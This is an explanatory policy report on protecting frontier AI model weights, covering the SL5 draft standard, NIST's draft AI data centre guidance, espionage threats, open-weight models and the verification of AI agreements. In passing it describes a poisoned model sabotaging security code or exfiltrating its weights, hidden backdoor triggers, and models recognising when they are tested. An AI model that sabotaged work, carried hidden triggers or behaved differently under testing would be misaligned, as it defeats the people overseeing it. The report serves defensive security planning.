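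The White House's June 2026 memorandum offers willing companies help with vetting, but government involvement could lead to restrictions on foreign employees. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, until the industry objected. A company that lost many of its best researchers this way might decide that the added security did not justify the loss. The two-person rule would still be necessary, because official vetting did not stop Snowden or Jack Teixeira.

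Hostile data may be the hardest of these problems. A model needs new text, code and images, and an attacker can plant material in them that changes the model's behaviour. The draft would require all outside data to be held in a separate area until software had screened it, with anything suspicious sent to a person. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers and that success will require research breakthroughs.

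Human review cannot make up for what the software misses. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains roughly 7.5 trillion words, which would take one person about 250,000 years of full-time work to read at 250 words a minute. If the software flagged one document in a thousand, reading the flagged documents would still take about 250 years. The draft therefore lets companies review a sample of the flagged data, but reviewers would never see an attack that the software failed to flag.

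This weakness increases the risk of sabotage more than the risk of theft. The outbound limit would still prevent a poisoned model inside an enclave from quickly sending out its own weights. But the model could write subtly faulty security software or spoil research results, and the company might trust its work because it came from the most secure part of the network.

The paper also leaves open whether any long-distance connection can withstand a leading state, even with two encryption devices. A state might know of flaws in both devices or have tampered with them before delivery. If no connection is safe enough, a company would have to move large volumes of data between cities by courier, which would slow research and make the couriers a new target. It could avoid this by putting everyone in one place, but staff in other cities would have to move or work on something less sensitive.

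### Where a company would need the state

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. The draft standard is more specific about what a company can do and what officials could add.

| Need | What a company can do | What government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Disclosure forms, lawful record checks, interviews | Classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers |
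| Encryption between sites | Two commercially available devices | Devices that the NSA certifies for government secrets |
| Trustworthy components | Inspection, testing, lists of approved makers | Access to the Pentagon's programme of trusted chip factories |
| Approval of buildings | Certification by its own security chief | Accreditation by an official |

Self-certification is the least convincing item in the middle column, because the security chief works for the company being inspected and may face pressure to approve the building in time for an expensive training run. The paper itself raises the question of whether private certification provides meaningful assurance. An independent accreditor would need to know how spy agencies break into buildings, though it would not have to be a spy agency itself.

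Companies also lack governments' classified threat intelligence, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Without it, a company may spend heavily on shielding while an attacker recruits one of its suppliers.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to develop the missing pieces. Thiergart's team has begun prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to a 2026 profile by MATS, a research training programme. The draft does not estimate how much the rules slow people down, but these trials could show it.

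A data centre that only runs finished models is a much easier project. RAND's study of secure inference data centres proposes dividing the system into strictly separate parts, connecting them through one-way data diodes, and using mathematical proofs to check the most important components. According to the study, engineers could build one today with proven technology. Users would have to accept fixed software, few connections and tight limits on physical access, so the study recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Intelligence agencies already work under similar restrictions, and most of them need to use models more than to train new ones.

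## The US government's draft guidance for AI data centres

A private group wrote the SL5 draft, but the US government had already called for a standard of its own. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has a heading on building high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. A year later, NIST, the Commerce Department's standards body, published draft guidance on AI data centres in response. The guidance is voluntary for companies and covers only the computers inside the building. By law, it does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve it. These systems probably include most of the high-security data centres described in the Action Plan.

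### A few lines in the Action Plan

A short passage in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI policies, gives two reasons for building high-security data centres: AI is already good at processing raw intelligence, and agencies will probably use it with some of their most sensitive data. The data centres must therefore be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This standard is close to RAND's description of SL5, though the plan does not use RAND's scale.

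The plan recommends two actions. The first is for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including its AI testing centre (then called CAISI), to lead the creation of "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", working with industry and, where appropriate, government-funded research centres. The second is for agencies to make more use of classified computing. Neither action has a deadline or a budget, and the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the plan does not formally bind agencies or companies.

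Another part of the plan would keep adversaries' technology out of the computers, energy supply and telecoms that AI depends on. The plan would also have the Defense Department arrange priority access to cloud companies' machines in a national emergency. This access would help with secret work only if officials had already approved the machines for it.

### Guidance written for supercomputers

NIST based its draft on its guidance for scientific supercomputers, which its staff had developed over several years with the people who run the machines. Guo (2024), who leads the work, explains that common guidance was needed because institutions with supercomputers often work in isolation, and their machines are so complex and different that security knowledge is hard to share. In February 2024, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) published *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223),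 which divides a supercomputer into four zones and analyses the threats to it.

The next document, SP 800-234, set out security controls based on that analysis. The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), had co-authors from Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia, NASA and the Defense Department's supercomputing programme. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. NIST sorts the catalogue into low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much harm a breach would do. In the final version, NIST (2026) starts from the moderate baseline, tailors 60 controls to supercomputers and describes the result as "performance-conscious".

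Performance matters because one slow part can hold up the whole machine. When NIST (2023) released the first draft of SP 800-223, it listed performance requirements among the reasons why supercomputers are hard to secure. AI training has the same difficulty. Suppose 10,000 chips train a model together in steps of 10 seconds, and each chip must wait for all the others before starting the next step. A security program interrupts each chip for half a second, at random, once in every 10,000 steps. A chip working alone would lose only one part in 200,000 of its time. In the cluster, the chance that at least one chip pauses during a given step is:

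1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

Nearly two-thirds of the steps would take half a second longer. The cluster would lose about 3 per cent of its time, equivalent to leaving 300 chips idle. Installing an update can waste more time, because restarting the servers interrupts a job that may run for weeks.

Operators resist putting ordinary security software on every server. Dividing the machine into zones lets them run the slowest checks at the entrance and leave the chips free to calculate, but an intruder who gets past the entrance may meet fewer checks.

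### Four zones for an AI data centre

The July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, applies the same four zones to AI. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes this as a reference architecture, a generic plan that different operators can use to compare their systems. Tomlinson works at NIST's AI testing centre.

A user's question first reaches the access zone, which connects the data centre to outside networks. There an AI gateway checks the user's identity, filters the question, limits how much each user can ask and sends the question to a suitable server. The server is in the computing zone, where AI chips train and run models. Any document the model needs comes from the storage zone, which also holds training data and saved models. The answer returns through the gateway. Administrators work through the management zone, which contains the software that schedules jobs, configures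 servers and collects logs.

Bulk data enters and leaves through separate transfer machines. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that some high-security data centres could limit the rate of traffic in both directions, but neither they nor the SL5 draft gives a figure.

Most of the comparison with scientific supercomputers concerns equipment and software:

| Feature | Scientific supercomputer | AI data centre |
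|---|---|---|
| Main work | Simulations and data analysis | Training and running models |
| Numbers | Usually 32 or 64 bits | Often 16 bits, increasingly 8 |
| Main storage | Fast shared file systems | Object storage, with faster layers for active data |
| Job scheduling | Slurm, a queueing program | Slurm or, increasingly, Kubernetes, which manages cloud software |
| Outside contact | Researchers who log in and move files | Also requests from other software and live outside data |

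Object storage keeps each file as a separate item with a label, which makes very large collections cheaper to store. Using shorter numbers in a model saves time and memory but also makes the model quicker to steal.

The last row matters most for security. A commercial AI data centre may accept questions from millions of strangers, so its access zone is more exposed than a supercomputer's. A classified data centre has far fewer users, all with clearances. Venado, the Los Alamos machine that runs o3, is a scientific supercomputer, so the older guidance may suit it better than parts of the new draft.

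### Threats below the operating system

Guo and Tomlinson describe 14 groups of threats and challenges. They include insiders, poisoned training data, hidden instructions in prompts and the copying of a model through its answers. The authors count AI agents as possible insiders because the agents have access and act on their own. Several other threats come from the machinery:

- Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and update the server from a distance. An attacker who controls it can change how the server starts and may reach the main system.
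- If a chip does not clear its memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left.
- In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory cells so often that neighbouring bits change. Researchers have used the method on graphics processors to make a model much less accurate.
- AI software depends on many outside components. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious one called torchtriton among those that PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit, installs.
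- Some faulty chips pass factory tests and then produce wrong results without any warning. No attacker is involved, but the errors can spoil training, and staff might mistake them for sabotage.

Sharing a data centre creates a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator wants to keep malicious code off its machines. Los Alamos and OpenAI faced a version of this on Venado, where the laboratory is both user and operator.

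The draft has some errors that reviewers should catch. In one sentence, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use by attackers has fallen "by more than 1,000 since 2018", with no unit given. Another passage describes the private fibre that Microsoft uses to train models across several sites, then warns that linking data centres requires exposing internal networks to public infrastructure. Private fibre can avoid much of that exposure, though someone could still tap the cable.

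### Measures without numbers

The draft guidance groups its recommendations under six headings and describes the list as incomplete. Operators should log questions and answers, and use AI to screen prompts before they reach the main model. Within the system, they should monitor for unusual use of data and unusual traffic between programs. They should also adopt "zero trust", which means continuously checking every user, device and program, even on the internal network.

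Hardware should verify software before running it, and confidential computing should protect data during processing. A person should approve serious actions, such as putting a new model into service. When a chip fails, the system should recalculate only the lost work instead of returning to the last checkpoint. Designers should plan security and ways to verify it from the start.

The draft guidance is sound general advice, but it is not detailed enough for an engineer to build a data centre from it. It does not specify how long to keep logs, how many people must approve an action or which attackers the whole system should stop. It also overstates the protection that two of the measures provide. It says zero trust prevents the theft of a model even if an attacker has compromised one component, but that depends on the component, since control of the server that releases the encryption keys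 might be enough to steal the model. It also says confidential computing ensures that data centre operators cannot reach protected data, but it does not discuss physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

### The building, the suppliers and the staff

Guo and Tomlinson do not cover the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain or the staff, which they leave to a related initiative. They describe threats from suppliers and insiders but offer few measures specific to either. RAND's nine categories of attack on model weights include entering the building, tampering with suppliers' products and recruiting employees, and the draft leaves most defences against these three for later. Power and cooling matter too, because an attacker who shuts down the cooling pumps can halt a training run without getting into the computers.

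The only public work on these subjects so far is a workshop. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* announced the online event for 22 and 23 July 2026, a few days before the draft appeared, with the Defense Department's supercomputing programme as co-organiser. The agenda (NIST, 2026) has sessions on facilities, staff and supply chains, and a talk by Tomlinson on a framework for a wider standard. No guidance on these subjects appears to have followed.

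The agenda also includes talks on several standards that NIST could draw on. Lisa Thiergart was to present the SL5 draft, and Jair Aguirre of RAND was to present a standard for SL3. Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force was to speak about adapting the construction rules for SCIFs to AI data centres. Tom Green of the University of Bristol was to discuss applying a security framework from Britain's NCSC to an AI supercomputer, presumably Isambard-AI. NIST has not announced which level of attacker its own standard should address.

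Guo and Tomlinson took comments on the draft until 25 September. By early December, NIST did not appear to have published the comments or a revised version, so it is not publicly known what most respondents wanted to change.

NIST took a year to finalise SP 800-223 after the first draft, and another 27 months to publish the final supercomputer overlay. At the same pace, it would finish its AI analysis in the summer of 2027 and the matching controls in the autumn of 2029. It may go faster this time because it can reuse much of that overlay. Otherwise the controls would come too late to guide the buildings and chips that companies need to meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

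### How far the draft meets the Action Plan's aim

The Action Plan called for data centres that can resist attacks by the most capable states. Guo and Tomlinson mention such attackers but do not work out what would stop them. They also intend to build on an overlay that starts from NIST's moderate baseline, although they could choose a stricter one for AI. They fairly describe the draft as groundwork, and it is more useful to a commercial operator looking for weak points than to an agency commissioning a data centre for secrets.

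Another obstacle is that NIST cannot set binding rules for military and intelligence systems. The Committee on National Security Systems sets those rules and would have to adopt any NIST guidance for them, as it did with Instruction 1253, which tells agencies how to choose controls for national security systems from NIST's catalogue. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies may also be writing a classified standard, in which case NIST's public draft would be only part of the government's response.

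Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's study from February, offers a more detailed test. It compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre where one company trains frontier models on its own machines. Its main finding is that the standards work well for the systems they were designed for, but that AI training was not one of them. NIST's draft addresses the study's six main gaps unevenly:

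| Gap in existing standards | Treatment in NIST's draft |
|---|---|
| Huge flows of data between chips, with no practical point to inspect them | Recommends looking for unusual patterns, but not how to do so at full speed |
| Management systems through which one break-in can spread across a cluster | Explains the threat; no specific rules for isolating them |
| Firmware, and dependence on a few hardware makers | Recommends hardware that verifies software; leaves the supply chain for later |
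| Checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model | Covers their use after failures, but not their theft |
| Detecting and containing an intruder without wasting expensive computing time | Calls for more monitoring; no plans for responding |
| Buildings and electronic emissions | Leaves buildings for later; does not discuss emissions |

The draft's omission of checkpoints should be easy to fix. Someone who steals a checkpoint from late in a training run gets most of the value of the finished model. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends guarding checkpoint storage as strictly as the most privileged systems. Inspecting traffic between chips is much harder, and new guidance cannot help much until engineers have equipment that can do it.

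The think tank recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and adding an overlay for AI. The SL5 draft also consists of additions to NIST's catalogue, so NIST could combine the two approaches, for instance by writing one overlay for ordinary commercial data centres and a stricter one for those that spies are most likely to target.

### How voluntary guidance becomes a contract term

A private company has to follow a NIST publication only when a customer makes it a condition of sale. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives two examples. Federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, require contractors to implement SP 800-53. Some purchases also require SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on supply chains.

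For an AI data centre, the process would probably go like this:

1. NIST turns its analysis into an overlay with numbered controls.
2. An agency chooses the controls that suit its data and writes them into a contract, or accepts only cloud services that officials have approved against them.
3. The supplier puts the controls in place, and an assessor or the agency checks them.
4. The supplier passes the relevant terms on to its subcontractors, such as the owner of the building.

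A supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract. If it claimed payment while misrepresenting its security, the government can also sue under the False Claims Act. In 2025 the defence contractor Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses paid $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in its contracts, including a NIST standard.

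SP 800-239 is not ready for use in contracts, because it has no numbered controls for a contract to require. Wiley Rein expects that the final guidance may still be adopted in contracts and commercial practice. The firm helps companies submit comments to NIST, so it has a reason to stress the draft's importance, but its examples support the prediction. It also observes that the recommended measures fall more heavily on data centre operators than on users or model owners. If contract terms followed the same pattern, a developer that rented its servers might have fewer duties than the data centre operator, even though the developer's own staff could copy the weights.

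Contract terms usually cover only the systems a supplier uses for the government's work. A developer could meet every requirement for a model on a classified network while keeping the same weights on less secure commercial servers, which a spy would target instead. Congress has told the Defense Department to write security standards for the AI it adopts. Those standards could narrow this gap, but only if the department extends them to the places where companies train and store their models.

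## How closely model weights should be guarded, and who decides

An American AI company largely decides for itself how well to guard its model weights until a government customer writes security requirements into a contract. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the president to change that. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, they argued on 30 November that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not "a private business decision".

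Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he complained that AI companies measured their security against "random tech startups" while building what they themselves expected to become a decisive weapon. The argument goes like this:

1. Whoever steals the weights of a leading model also gets its dangerous abilities.
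2. Rival states will try to steal them.
3. A company cannot keep out a capable state alone.
4. The government should therefore help companies to protect their weights, or compel them to.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that government involvement would improve security enough to justify its costs.

### What a thief would gain

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards, as Sella Nevo points out in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

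Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. An article in Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, which found that the United States controlled about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14 per cent. This shortage would limit how widely China could use a stolen model, but it would hardly affect a small team of hackers. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the two-terabyte weights file from the earlier example, and at roughly $30,000 each they would cost $750,000. Running millions of copies to do office work or AI research would take vastly more chips.

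Instead of stealing a model, a rival could also wait for a similar one to be released for free. According to the same article, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and many of them are open-weight. Leads within the United States can be even shorter. Rosen and Covino write in *After Mythos* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly showed hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release.

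Seven months can still matter, because an attacker with the best flaw-finding model could use it while defenders were still repairing their systems. A rival could also use a stolen model to help build its successor, so the benefit might last after the stolen model was out of date. The average gap also describes only models that the public can use. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that companies keep considerably more capable models in-house, sometimes for months. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of these models would do the most harm.

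The case for protecting weights against states is therefore strong for an unreleased model with unusual abilities and weak for one that open-weight models have already matched. Requiring SL5 for both would waste most of the money spent on protecting the second.

### China's mixed motives

Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, doubts that China wants the most advanced American models as much as Americans assume. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his April testimony to a congressional commission, he says American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, whatever the expense, while Chinese companies are racing to spread cheap models that are good enough for most work. China blocks American AI services, and by April it had not bought any of the American chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy.

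Chinese officials also have reason to distrust a stolen model. Its developer might have planted a hidden trigger in it, and researchers have planted one using only 250 documents. Lohn adds that code leaked from Anthropic this spring included a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. A thief might accept this risk in a hacking tool but not in a system that advises generals.

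Even so, Lohn thinks the motive for theft is growing. The best models now offer a practical advantage in hacking, and China could not try Mythos without stealing it. The companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which a spy might want more than the weights.

There is plenty of evidence of attempts to get American AI by other means. Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, according to Lohn. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic told investors people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. The public record does not appear to include a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state, though a successful thief would have good reason to hide it. The evidence supports planning for an attempt, but it does not show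 that theft is China's main route to better AI.

### What companies can do alone

AI companies have started to handle security more like defence contractors. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with tented spaces and turnstiles. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where its most advanced AI group works.

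These measures help against a bribed employee or a false applicant, but outsiders have found serious weaknesses elsewhere. The consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and staff at AI companies, for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). An article on the defence website War on the Rocks (2025) reports some of the findings, including attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre and Chinese-made parts that could give an intruder a way in. Paralysing a data centre is sabotage rather than theft of weights, and a company could fix some of the weaknesses that allow such low-cost attacks without government help.

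Companies lack the government's knowledge of foreign spies. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith argues that American counterintelligence must follow important technology into private companies because Chinese intelligence has strong reason to do the same. This part of the case is convincing because a company cannot gather such intelligence itself.

Even the government's help may not be enough. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, uses the term "security doomer" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he accepts that this view is reasonable, since attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. He still considers weights a good thing to protect, and their large file size makes them easier to defend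 than most secrets. Making theft harder also helps even when security is imperfect, because even a leading intelligence service can run only a few of its most resource-intensive operations at a time.

### Help, conditions and orders

A president who accepted the argument could offer companies help, attach conditions to things they want, or try to give them orders. The June 2026 memorandum already offers help to willing companies. It is doubtful that he could go further on his own. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds the Defense Production Act and export rules promising for some purposes, but concludes that a full system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need a new law. A Lawfare article on compulsory vetting of models also singles out the Defense Production Act and dismisses two other possible legal bases fairly quickly. Neither analysis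 is specifically about guarding weights, but an order to guard them would raise many of the same questions.

Lohn proposes compulsory security standards for companies that can afford them. California's AI safety law uses annual revenue of $500 million as one of its thresholds, and a federal law could do the same. If Congress will not pass one, he suggests that CISA might issue security directives to AI companies, as the agency responsible for pipelines and railways has done in those industries under two presidents. He also wants Congress to demand proof of good security before it gives the industry energy, money or relief from regulation.

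Because the largest developers want these benefits, attaching conditions to them would reach those companies without extending to every start-up, as a general order would. RAND studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and warned that strict rules could hold back innovation and keep small firms out. Even with conditions, somebody would have to inspect the companies.

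*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving government scientists and security agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, and the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in large banks. This would address the main weakness of the present arrangement, in which a company chooses both how strong its security is and who judges it.

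### Ideas, staff and copied answers

Model weights are only one of the things a rival might want. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart recalled an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google. RAND thinks most frontier developers may already take many of the basic measures for protecting their training methods. Rivals can also buy training data openly. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that American firms sell data to Chinese AI companies, and argues that officials could use existing law to stop these sales.

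A rival can also copy a model by training another one on its answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of doing so in February 2026, and Mahmood told a congressional committee that Chinese developers open fraudulent accounts to do this. The remedy is disputed. An article in War on the Rocks argues that nobody could enforce a ban, because any legitimate customer can turn answers into training data. It also argues that American companies use the method too. Lohn adds that it is unclear whether existing American law prohibits it.

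The weights are still worth protecting, because a rival who trains a model on the original model's answers usually gets a weaker one. Stolen weights also let a rival skip training, the stage where a shortage of chips hurts most.

Staff are a security risk, but the lead in AI also depends on them. Excluding foreign researchers would remove some spies, but also many honest people, some of whom would then work for competitors abroad. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that vetting based on individual risk would let companies keep recruiting the world's best researchers. Lohn agrees that the United States should attract foreign talent, since unwelcoming American policies have helped China to recruit. A citizenship rule would be simpler to apply, but it would not have excluded Edward Snowden or Jack Teixeira, both American citizens who leaked classified information.

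### What isolation costs

The stricter requirements of SL5 would slow research, especially for people who experiment directly on the weights. A company that adopted these requirements before its competitors might fall behind, which is a reason to apply them to all the leading developers at the same time.

Isolation also keeps out people who look for faults. According to Bengio and colleagues, testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often recognise that they are being tested. Outside testers are therefore more useful when they can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, but a sealed network makes that access the hardest to give. A company could clear a few testers to work inside the network. They would be easier to control than a large, varied group but might miss more faults.

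Restricting a model to a few hundred people also gives them, and the officials they report to, an advantage that nobody else can examine. Some of the rules are already hidden from the public. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that members of Congress had criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". In October, the government had still not published its framework for frontier models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered.

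Most of what the public needs to know would be of little use to a thief: who may use the strongest models, for what purposes, which official can stop them, and who checks that official. A government could publish all of this and still keep the weights secure. Defenders of secrecy can fairly object to publishing a data centre's defences, because that would help thieves.

### Open-weight models in government

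An agency can avoid many of these problems by using a model that anyone may download. Its weights are not secret, so administrators can copy them between approved machines and security officers can inspect all the software. The supplier does not see the questions and cannot withdraw the model. That independence has become more attractive. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. A foreign ministry that relied on either model through its developer's service would have had to stop work or switch to another model.

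Inspection cannot rule out a hidden trigger, however, and developers often keep their training data secret even when they publish the weights. Lohn cites a study by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told that it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. The study does not show that anyone intended this, but the result is worrying for a government that wants a model to write software. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a further weakness. An agency that runs an open-weight model must supply the monitoring that a commercial developer would normally provide.

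A model on an isolated network can still give bad advice. An agency could reduce that risk by choosing a developer in a friendly country and restricting the model to work that people can check, such as translation. For the hardest tasks, it would also have to accept a model some months behind the best closed ones.

American policy on open-weight models has conflicting aims. The 2025 Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, favours these models because many agencies and businesses hold data that they cannot send to a supplier of closed models, and because open-weight models could become world standards. It lets developers decide whether to release them. But the most popular open-weight models are increasingly Chinese. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, reports that Chinese models rose from 1 per cent of the world's AI work in late 2024 to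 30 per cent at the end of 2025. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House began to consider banning American businesses from using Chinese models, according to Dagher.

Such a ban would affect users more than the models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export rules can reduce the risks of published weights only at certain points. The United States could keep a Chinese model out of its own agencies fairly easily, but it could not stop a criminal from downloading one.

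Britain has concentrated on practical uses and testing. In January 2026, the government recruited a small team of specialists, funded by Meta, to spend a year building open-source AI tools for public services, including transport, public safety and defence. A department can run such tools with an open-weight model on its own network. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Britain does not appear to have a general rule on when its security agencies may use open-weight models, or which countries' models they may use.

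### How a guarded project looks to a rival

If the United States moved its best developers into one heavily guarded site, China might decide that it could no longer steal the results and offer to negotiate. Or it might conclude that the United States was secretly building a decisive weapon and try to stop it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted the more hostile reaction. They argued that a government project aimed at dominance would provoke rivals to sabotage it, first through spies and hackers and eventually perhaps with missiles. They expected this threat to deter every major power from seeking dominance, and called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also wanted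 weights strongly protected against terrorists. These aims are hard to reconcile, because the defences would need to keep terrorists out while ideally still letting a rival state see what was going on.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, replied that month. They doubted that sabotage could reliably halt a rival's programme and warned that attempts might escalate. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more sympathetic to deterrence, but argued that it needs clear limits, and that rivals must be able to see when someone is approaching them, well before the danger point. Secrecy would make those limits harder to monitor.

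Strong security may also reduce the pressure on developers to race. If a rival can steal each new model, a leading developer that pauses for safety tests gives up its lead and gets nothing in return. If the weights are secure, it can use part of its lead for testing. Belfield goes further and proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together at secured sites. He expects a joint project to seem more legitimate and less hostile than a purely national one, and would eventually seek agreements with adversaries. However, China might reasonably find an alliance of its rivals just as threatening as a national project.

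How rivals react depends largely on whether a government hides the whole project or only the weights. The government could announce the site's location, size and purpose, publish some test results and invite discussion of limits without making theft easier. A rival that saw only a fence and a growing electricity supply would have to guess what the site was for, and military planners tend to assume the worst.

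### Inspectors in a sealed data centre

Under an agreement to limit dangerous AI, each side would need a way to check the other's compliance. Weight security would make this easier in some respects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that if weights cannot leave a data centre, inspectors who watch that data centre closely can monitor every copy of the model, which nobody can do if copies exist elsewhere.

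A slow outside connection could also give an inspector evidence that a data centre was not secretly training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could answer questions in text but could not usefully join a large training run, which requires chips to exchange far more data. The SL5 draft sets a similar limit on outbound data to prevent theft, but around much larger groups of chips.

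Countries might also want to test each other's models. In principle, confidential computing with attestation would let both sides approve the test program, run it on the real weights and see only the result. But Scher and Thiergart caution that today's chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and the country being inspected would have physical control of the machine.

Where the technology is too weak, one suggestion is to give inspectors more access to count chips, install cameras and interview staff. Strict security makes this difficult. The SL5 draft forbids unescorted visitors in the most sensitive rooms, and a company's engineers are unlikely to welcome a team that might include Chinese intelligence officers. Staff who give interviews or use whistleblower programmes would also need protection from laws that punish people for revealing secrets.

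Designers could reduce the conflict by planning for inspection from the start, with separate spaces where visitors could count chips and check connections without seeing anyone's work. Adding these spaces later to a shielded building would be expensive. Scher and Thiergart also observe that strong security and chip controls could remove the need for an agreement, at least for a time, if they left frontier AI entirely in American hands. Washington might then be less willing to negotiate, even though its guarded data centres would make an agreement easier to check.

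### Between a locked building and a free download

Developers have several options between sealing a model off and publishing it that let outsiders use or examine the model without giving them the weights.

| Form of access | What it reveals | What it withholds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Answers to permitted questions | Weights, training data and internal workings | A rival can train on the answers |
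| Supervised access on site | Internal workings, and perhaps the weights, under supervision | Copies to take away | Few people can take part, and they remember ideas |
| Attested hardware | Agreed test results and proof of which model ran | The weights from the tester, and the questions from the owner | Physical attacks on the chips |
| Staged release | The working model, to chosen partners first | The model from everyone else, for a time | Whoever chooses the partners gains power |

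Access through an interface suits ordinary customers and many researchers, because the developer can block misuse and close accounts. But testers who see only the model's answers may not know whether the developer has changed the model since the last test.

Supervised access resembles the trusted research environments that hospitals use. A visiting specialist works on the developer's premises and leaves only with results that the developer has checked. This would allow a much deeper examination than is possible through an interface, and resident examiners could do it continuously. The developer's checker would have to keep secrets from leaking without blocking embarrassing findings, so an independent person should settle disputes.

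Attested hardware is most useful when both sides have secrets. An intelligence agency could run classified test questions on a company's unreleased model without showing the questions to the company or taking a copy of the weights. If the two sides trust each other not to attack the machine, today's chips may be good enough for this.

The June 2026 order uses staged release, which gives chosen defenders a head start but makes companies outside the group wait. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order also calls for protecting the developer's intellectual property during the government's early access.

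The choice of partners also affects allies. Conner says it is unclear whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI depends on American developers for most of the models it tests, so if Washington restricted sharing, Britain might be able to examine the most powerful models only after release.
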